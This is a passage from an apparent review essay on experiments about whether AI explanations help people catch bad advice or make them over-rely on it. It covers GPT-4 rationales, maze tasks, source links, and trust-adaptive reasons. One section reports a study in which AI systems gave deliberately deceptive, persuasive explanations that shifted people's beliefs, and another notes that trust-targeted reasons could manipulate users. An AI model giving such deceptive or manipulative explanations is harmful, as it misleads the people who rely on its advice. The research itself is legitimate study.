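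The 2024 paper's own figures don't support this account. It measured engagement by counting mouse clicks. Among people without advice, those who clicked about 2.7 times as much were 39 points less likely to pass an entry that GPT-4 had rejected on a factual criterion. Among people with rationales, the drop was 28.5 points smaller, or about 11 points. The paper treats this difference as an increase in overriding, but people with rationales who clicked more were, if anything, more likely to follow GPT-4 and reject the entry.

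Clicks are a poor measure of engagement. Evaluators who rejected an entry also had to select the criterion it had failed, which may have added a click. Someone who clicks a lot could be examining the entry closely or could be lost in the interface.

By 2025, Lane and colleagues had dropped the emphasis on closer engagement and described an "oversight paradox", in which explanations meant to strengthen people's judgement make them rely on the AI more. Ayoubi says the team had first expected people to decide better with more information. According to Wright, the team goes further in the newest version and argues that people who read persuasive rationales stop checking for themselves, so they make fewer "productive overrides", in which they correctly reject bad advice.

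The later interpretation fits the data much better. Evaluators spent about as long on each entry with rationales as without them, so those who read the rationales probably had less time for the application. But all versions of the analysis use the same 3,002 decisions, so the newer ones do not independently confirm one another. Good evidence supports the finding that rationales made people accept more rejections on matters of judgement, and there is no sign that they improved decisions. It is much less certain how many good ideas evaluators rejected because of the rationales.

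### Why the results differ

The results most likely differ because the two groups saw different kinds of explanation. When a rule's inputs are visible, users can adjust them. For example, an allocator who thinks last week's sales were unusual can change that number and calculate a new answer. A paragraph from GPT-4 describing an application as vague and unconvincing contains no number to change. The reader can compare it with the application, but GPT-4 has already picked out the details that fit that description.

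The Tapestry interviews suggest that stories mattered in both experiments. Allocators made up their own stories about the rule, which led them away from its recommendation, while evaluators received a story that supported it. *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) reports an experiment in which stories about objective information changed people's beliefs, mainly by fitting the facts. A story can fit the facts and still be wrong, as with the customer who bought four handbags. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 more when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across criteria. Bakdash and Kantarcioglu (2026) experimentally varied how persuasive written rationales were and found that persuasive ones made people no more accurate than a prediction alone did.

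The contrast may also be partly due to allocators doing the same job every week, while evaluators had a twelve-minute introduction and a timer. Someone with no time to form her own view has little basis for questioning a fluent paragraph. But experience alone can't explain the contrast, because MIT Solve's experts responded to rationales much as the students did. Time pressure could still help explain it, since all the evaluators had the same timer.

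The tasks also differed, in that allocators chose a quantity while evaluators judged quality. Rationales didn't increase agreement on factual criteria, which people could check in the application, and this suggests that the kind of question matters. However, people already agreed with 82% of the factual rejections that came without a rationale, so there was less room for a rationale to persuade them.

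Working with numbers doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make people override explained advice. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment on used-car prices, written rationales made people follow the AI slightly more often. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on apartment prices, people who could see the formula corrected its worst errors less than people who couldn't. Tapestry's allocators, by contrast, corrected their rule too much. The people pricing apartments were laypeople, who may have had fewer theories of their own about what the formula missed.

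Experience may therefore matter most when the explanation is a rule. Researchers could test this by giving allocators the same recommended quantity with either a visible formula or a written rationale, and telling them all the same thing about who built the model. If the formula increased overrides and the rationale reduced them, the kind of explanation would account for much of the difference between the two experiments' results.

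### When mistakes injure people

A wrong decision in either experiment could mean lost sales for a store or a lost place in a competition for an entrepreneur. Written rationales probably have the same effect on agreement when decisions are more dangerous, because lay people judging moles also followed both right and wrong diagnoses more often when the diagnoses came with reasons. It is less clear whether physicians respond the same way.

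The Tapestry result carries over less well, because the value of an override depends on the worst error it could prevent. Suppose an allocator makes 100 overrides, of which 95 lose €20 each and five save €100 each. She has lost €1,400 overall and should have followed the model. Now suppose a doctor overrides 100 recommended drug doses. Ninety-five of the overrides each delay a patient's recovery by an hour, and one of the other five prevents a fatal overdose. Most people would want the doctor to keep overriding, although she is wrong as often as the allocator.

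In innovation screening, it also matters which decision counts as cautious. According to Okoone, the researchers think written explanations might be useful in fraud detection or quality control, where an extra rejection usually leads to a closer look. At MIT Solve, nobody looks at a rejected entry again. The equivalent in child protection is closing a report without a visit, so a persuasive reason for closing it could leave a child in danger. Measuring agreement with experts wouldn't reveal such harm, but hospital records like those in the Colorado trial might.

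A hospital should be especially careful about copying Tapestry's use of respected colleagues. Their involvement made allocators more willing to follow a model they couldn't inspect, and this improved results because the model's advice was better than the allocators' corrections. If a senior doctor helped build a model that recommends a dangerous dose for some patients, her reputation may make colleagues less likely to question the recommendation.

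## What makes people check an explanation

Neither Tapestry's simple stock rule nor GPT-4's written reasons improved people's decisions. To catch a bad recommendation, people have to look into it and have some way of telling that it is bad. Researchers have studied this with simpler tasks, varying how much work it takes to check an explanation, how much a right answer pays, and whether people can see the evidence.

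### When people are as good as the AI

By 2020, several experiments had reported that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these experiments the AI was much better at the task than the people, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more often. In one experiment, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone managed 87%.

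Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 people they recruited online judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, or thereabouts. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted passages in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

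On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when explanations were added. The 89% was also higher than the AI's accuracy alone. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. But when the explanation covered only the AI's preferred answer, people judging beer reviews or solving logic questions did better if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong.

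The book reviews were an exception. Explanations raised people's accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned the right answer after each review, so they may have stopped trusting the AI after seeing it make obvious errors. Alternatively, the particular reviews used may explain the exception. The AI was wrong about only eight of the 50 reviews in each set and seven of the 20 logic questions, so one or two unusual items could change the results for wrong advice.

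Bansal and colleagues also tried giving the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, even when a researcher picked the highlighted passages by hand. Poor highlighting by the software therefore wasn't the main problem.

### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this kind of result comes from people choosing how to spend their effort. Reading the AI's argument about a logic question takes about as much work as solving the question, so people who want to save effort accept the answer without reading the argument, and the rest solve the question themselves. Psychologists often explain such results differently, as the effect of mental shortcuts such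 as trusting anything that comes with a reason.

They describe this model in words, but a simple version in numbers shows what it predicts. Suppose that someone has to find the way out of a maze, that a right answer is worth 100 points to her, and that the AI is right 80% of the time. If she follows it without looking, she can expect 80 points. Solving a large maze herself costs her effort worth 40 points, which leaves 60. Now suppose the AI draws its route on the maze, and tracing the route costs only 5 points. She finds every mistake, but then has to solve the one maze in five where the route fails, which costs 8 points on average. That leaves 87, so checking is her best choice. The table gives this case and three others:

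| | Follow the AI | Solve it alone | Check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, route drawn (solving costs 5, checking 3) | 80 | 95 | 96 |
| Large maze, route drawn (solving costs 40, checking 5) | 80 | 60 | 87 |
| Large maze, route in words (solving costs 40, checking 15) | 80 | 60 | 77 |
| The same, with right answers worth 150 | 120 | 110 | 127 |

When a maze is small, a user will work through it herself even without an explanation, so an explanation prevents hardly any mistakes. When the maze is large, she will follow the AI blindly if it gives only an answer, but she will check the answer if the AI also draws the route. If the AI describes the route in words instead, tracing it takes too long, so she follows the AI blindly unless a right answer is worth more to her.

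In general, checking is better than following when

(1 − p) · b > c + (1 − p) · s

where p is the AI's accuracy, b is the value of a right answer, c is the cost of checking and s is the cost of solving the problem. The left side is what she can expect to gain by catching mistakes, and it shrinks as the AI improves. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the left side for the large maze with a drawn route is 5 and the right side is 7. She would stop checking, and would then miss all the mistakes that remained. If the model is right, better AI makes people check less unless checking gets cheaper too.

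### Five maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions on 731 people using a maze task. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI recommended one, correctly 80% of the time. Its explanation was a coloured route from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people followed wrong advice more often in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. Drawn routes made no clear difference at either size, but they reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes, so this result counts somewhat against their hypothesis. However, the estimate for those mazes was in the predicted direction, and each participant saw only three wrong answers at each size, so the routes may have helped a little.

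In the second experiment, some people got the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up", instead of a drawing. These people followed wrong advice more often than people with drawn routes, and about as often as people with no explanation. I find this the most convincing of the five experiments because the list and the drawing contained the same information, and differed only in how much work they took to use. The result also counts against the idea that people trust an answer more just because a reason comes with it, as did the placebo explanations shown to psychiatrists.

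In the third experiment, the researchers made mistakes obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this followed wrong advice, but there were only 15 of them. In practice, an AI that could mark the exact point where its reasoning failed could correct its answer instead.

In the fourth experiment, 114 participants followed wrong advice less often when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Most of the experiments in earlier sections paid people a fixed fee or very little for accuracy, so their participants may have checked less than a doctor with a real patient would. But a doctor's time is also worth more, which may discourage checking. In the last experiment, 76 people put a higher money value on explanations when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to read.

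The mazes suit the theory unusually well because every wrong explanation contained an error that anyone could see and recognise. The experiments therefore show that people will check an explanation when checking takes little effort and settles the question. They don't test what people do when a wrong answer comes with reasons that look sound, as GPT-4V's descriptions of harmless moles did.

### Routes and feature lists

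Fok and Weld's central argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) is that an explanation must let a person verify the AI's answer if it is to help the two do better together than either would alone. They compare this to a class of puzzles in computer science that take very long to solve but very little time to check. A completed sudoku is a familiar example, and a route drawn through a maze is similarly easy to check.

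A feature attribution usually doesn't make people check the explanation. If a bank's model lists existing debts as the main reason for a high risk score, the loan officer learns why the score is high, but not whether this applicant will repay. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that labels the review positive can accurately highlight the praise and still be wrong. But highlighting can settle some questions, such as where Albert Einstein was born, if the highlighted sentence gives the answer and comes from a trusted encyclopedia.

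Even an inaccurate AI can help people who are able to verify its answers. Suppose that someone choosing from a thousand possible labels for each photo is right 80% of the time, while the AI is right 10% of the time. If the AI's explanations always let her recognise when it is right, she can accept those answers and label the other photos herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. Without such explanations, she would have no reason to consult the AI.

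Small changes to a question can make the same explanation useless. If the task is to say which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them shows only that it can be reached. The AI would have to draw the shortest route to each exit. Even in the original task, a route that reaches the exit proves the answer right, but a route that goes through a wall doesn't prove it wrong, since there may be another way to the same exit. A user who spots a bad explanation therefore still has to solve the problem, and she may reject a right answer because the AI gave a bad reason for it.

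Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If the drawn route works, it makes no difference whether the AI found the exit that way. I think this is right for someone who can check the answer, but not for a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know what the bank's model did. It also doesn't apply to engineers and auditors, whom Fok and Weld explicitly leave out of their theory.

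People can't verify some answers when they make a decision, however good the explanation is. For example, whether a defendant will commit another crime or a borrower will default depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations made the AI's answers verifiable in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw just the AI's answers and confidence also did better than either alone.

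This split is almost suspiciously neat, and Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves. They count a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber among their five successes, but the earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, which Fok and Weld co-wrote, lists it among the experiments where people and the AI together did not beat the AI alone. Another of the five is the maze study. The other three successes are a weak basis for a general rule, though the long list of failures with feature attributions is harder to dismiss.

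### Looking up the evidence

Factual questions are a fairer test than mazes because people have to find and read the evidence that can settle them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and gave them answers attributed to "Theta", a fictitious language model. The researchers had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity to control which were right, which included an explanation and which included links to sources.

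Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Links led to a smaller increase for right answers and made people follow wrong answers less often. Few other displays in this report had both effects.

It isn't clear that checking caused the fall in reliance on wrong answers. Warren and colleagues report that participants clicked on a link only 22–28% of the time, so the links may have helped mainly because they came from credible sources. But credibility alone should have made wrong answers more convincing too. The links led to correct information, so the minority who clicked on them could have found the mistakes and caused the fall.

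Kim and colleagues also found that people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, an explanation might include the claim that Tokyo has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Paris, but list two Games for Tokyo and three for Paris. A reader can catch this without knowing anything about the Olympics. But only three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious. If a model wrote more consistent explanations, readers would also lose this clue, even though the model might not be right more often.

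In their fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues made the evidence much easier to reach by adding buttons that opened two documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with people checking more when checking is easier. In an early trial, people were so absorbed in the documents that they often ignored the AI, so the researchers had to change the question from whether a claim was true to whether participants would use the AI's verdict or do more research.

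They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. That gap is about three times as large as in the used-car experiment, although choosing to do more research is a milder step than rejecting the advice. The experiment can't show that the documents caused the gap, because there was no comparison group without them.

People read less when they got a written explanation. In the control group, whose text only restated the verdict, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who got a real explanation. But those who got explanations were not clearly worse at judging the verdicts. People used wrong verdicts 36% of the time in the control group, 39% with an ordinary rationale and 32% with an account of why the AI was more or less certain, and these differences could easily be chance. Some participants said they used the explanation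 as a summary, and that mismatches between it and the documents helped them notice errors.

This suggests that an explanation can save people some reading with little added overreliance, as long as they can look at the evidence when something seems wrong. I'd treat this finding cautiously, because each person saw only four wrong verdicts, and an increase in overreliance of a few percentage points would have been hard to detect. The documents can also mislead people. Some participants trusted evidence more when it contained statistics, although the screen didn't show where the figures came from.

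### Convincing reasons for false claims

If people can't look anything up, they have only the explanation to go on. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 people to rate the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then told them whether each statement was true, and they could revise their rating. About half of these answers were deliberately false. Some participants saw only "this is true" or "this is false", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

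False verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with a reason. Deceptive reasons were more persuasive than honest ones. This difference may be partly because people who start out roughly right have less room to move towards the truth than away from it. High scores on a test of careful thinking did not reliably protect participants from being misled.

Bad logic in the explanation itself did help. Participants found a reason less credible if the AI's verdict wouldn't have followed even if the reason were true. For example, to support a headline about the news network Newsmax planning to expand, GPT-3 said that the network had hired Donald Trump's former campaign manager. People can spot faulty logic, as they can a self-contradiction, without looking anything up. Here, they don't need to know whom Newsmax hired to see that the hire doesn't show that it plans to expand.

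The headline half of the experiment gives better evidence than the trivia half, where at least one item was mislabeled. One of the paper's examples is the statement that the black box in a plane is black, which the researchers counted as true. Their "deceptive" explanation, that black boxes are bright orange so that people can find them after a crash, was correct. The researchers had checked the explanations themselves, and if other trivia items contain similar mistakes, some participants who seemed to be deceived were learning something true.

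GPT-3 is also a very weak writer by current standards. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The false explanations people meet now are probably harder to resist than those in the experiment, and less likely to have noticeable flaws in their logic.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to change the procedure instead of the explanation. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs that do this. One made people wait before seeing the AI's advice, another showed the advice only if they asked for it, and the third made them give their own answer first. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these designs reduced overreliance but also made people follow correct advice less often. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for companies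 that want people to keep using their products.

Asking people to answer before they see a model's advice doesn't always reduce overreliance. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, had 298 people decide whether university students were likely to graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI. Half, chosen at random, saw the advice immediately, and the others had to answer first. The odds of following wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high for those who answered first, whether or not they saw an explanation.

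They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. Their accuracy rose from 67% before the advice to 73% after it, the same as the AI's.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put work into a case became more open to the AI's opinion. That may be so, but nobody predicted it beforehand. The AI was wrong about only four of the 15 students, and participants earned the same fee however well they did. Checking the AI's prediction was also nearly impossible, because nobody can look up whether a second-year student will graduate, and the explanation listed only the three facts that best fitted the prediction. Someone unsure of her own guess, with no way to test the AI's, may reasonably defer to it.

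Other results are mixed. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less when they had to answer first. In the skin-diagnosis experiment, the order made little difference to final accuracy. Answering first probably helps people who know enough to form a sound opinion of their own, though no one has tested this properly.

### Reasons chosen by how much people trust the AI

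A fixed procedure slows everyone down, including people who already doubt the AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to intervene only when a user trusted the AI too much or too little. Lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients, with advice from a simulated AI. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

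These ratings predicted what people did on the next problem. When their own diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% at other times. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% at other times.

So the researchers showed reasons *for* the AI's answer to people whose trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong to people whose trust was above 8. Both reduced the mistakes they were meant to reduce. The reasons worked less well when everyone saw them all the time, and constant supporting reasons made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate. The researchers then repeated the science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group:

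| | No reasons | Reasons chosen by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice followed when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

They also found that making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final answer reduced overreliance. Showing people with low trust the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds didn't help. That message was also misleading, because the AI wasn't doing any extra thinking.

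These improvements are large, but the groups were small and the comparison is imperfect. The reasons can change how much people later trust the AI, so the people with high trust in one group may differ from those in the other.

The method would also be hard to use outside a laboratory. It relies on people rating their trust after every problem and learning straight away whether the AI was right, which a hospital often finds out much later or never. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of earlier answers instead, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. The researchers also acknowledge that a system that selects reasons according to how much someone trusts it could just as easily be used to sell them something.

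If the results hold up, they are a problem for the theory about verification. A reason why a diagnosis might be wrong doesn't prove whether it is, but it seems to help by countering a known bias in the person's judgement. An explanation may therefore be useful even if it doesn't make an answer verifiable. Fok and Weld could reply that their claim is about people and AI doing better together than either does alone, which is a higher standard than doing better with the reasons than without them.

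### Where nurses looked

People may not check an explanation even when doing so takes little effort. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who plan shifts as part of their job. The software suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once without explanations and once with explanations of a few words, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

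With explanations, participants typically spent 23.7% of their viewing time on the suggestions and their explanations, up from 18.8% without them, and 63.5% on the shift plan, down from 71.2%. They accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions either way and were equally confident in their decisions.

Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reduced the need to check suggestions against the plan. The explanations may also have drawn attention away from the plan, which was the only place participants could check the suggestions. The claim that a shift has too many nurses is easy to test, because the plan shows how many are working and the software forecasts how many the ward will need. Similarly, people in the fact-checking experiment who had written explanations opened fewer documents.

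The change in where people looked may also be unimportant. More text in one part of the screen takes longer to read, which raises that part's share of viewing time even if people study the plan as carefully as before. Total viewing times didn't reliably change. The researchers don't report whether the suggestions were good, so we can't tell whether looking at the plan less did any harm.

The same study found that people can misread displays of uncertainty, which designers often recommend as a remedy for overreliance. The software drew a band around each forecast, with a wider band for a less certain forecast. When participants had to pick out the days with the most or least certain forecasts, they often chose the wrong ones, although the screen offered an explanation of the bands. A planner who makes the same mistake may check the wrong days. The bands also made participants less confident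 in their decisions.

### What the pooled results can show

Mishra and colleagues summarise two reviews that combined the results of many experiments. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. The other review, specifically about explanations, found that AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations gave no further benefit. The medical review with the heatmaps, described earlier, found no consistent benefit either.

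These averages would look much the same whether explanations help only when people can use them to verify an answer, are useless everywhere, or increase the following of right and wrong advice by amounts that cancel out. The first possibility fits because most experiments have used feature attributions on tasks where people can't use them to verify the answer. Telling the three apart would require sorting the experiments by how easily people could check the answers. Vaccaro and colleagues' main result isn't about explanations, since an AI can give advice without them.

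Experiments published since 2023 are a better test of the theory, because Fok and Weld couldn't have known the results when they proposed it. The circuit-board experiment supports it most clearly. Heatmaps helped the workers catch the AI's mistakes but didn't help the radiologists, and only the workers could check a marked spot by eye. The effect of source links in Kim and colleagues' experiment also fits the theory, if it came from the people who clicked on them. The most surprising result, given the theory, is how readily people stop looking at the evidence once they have an explanation to read.
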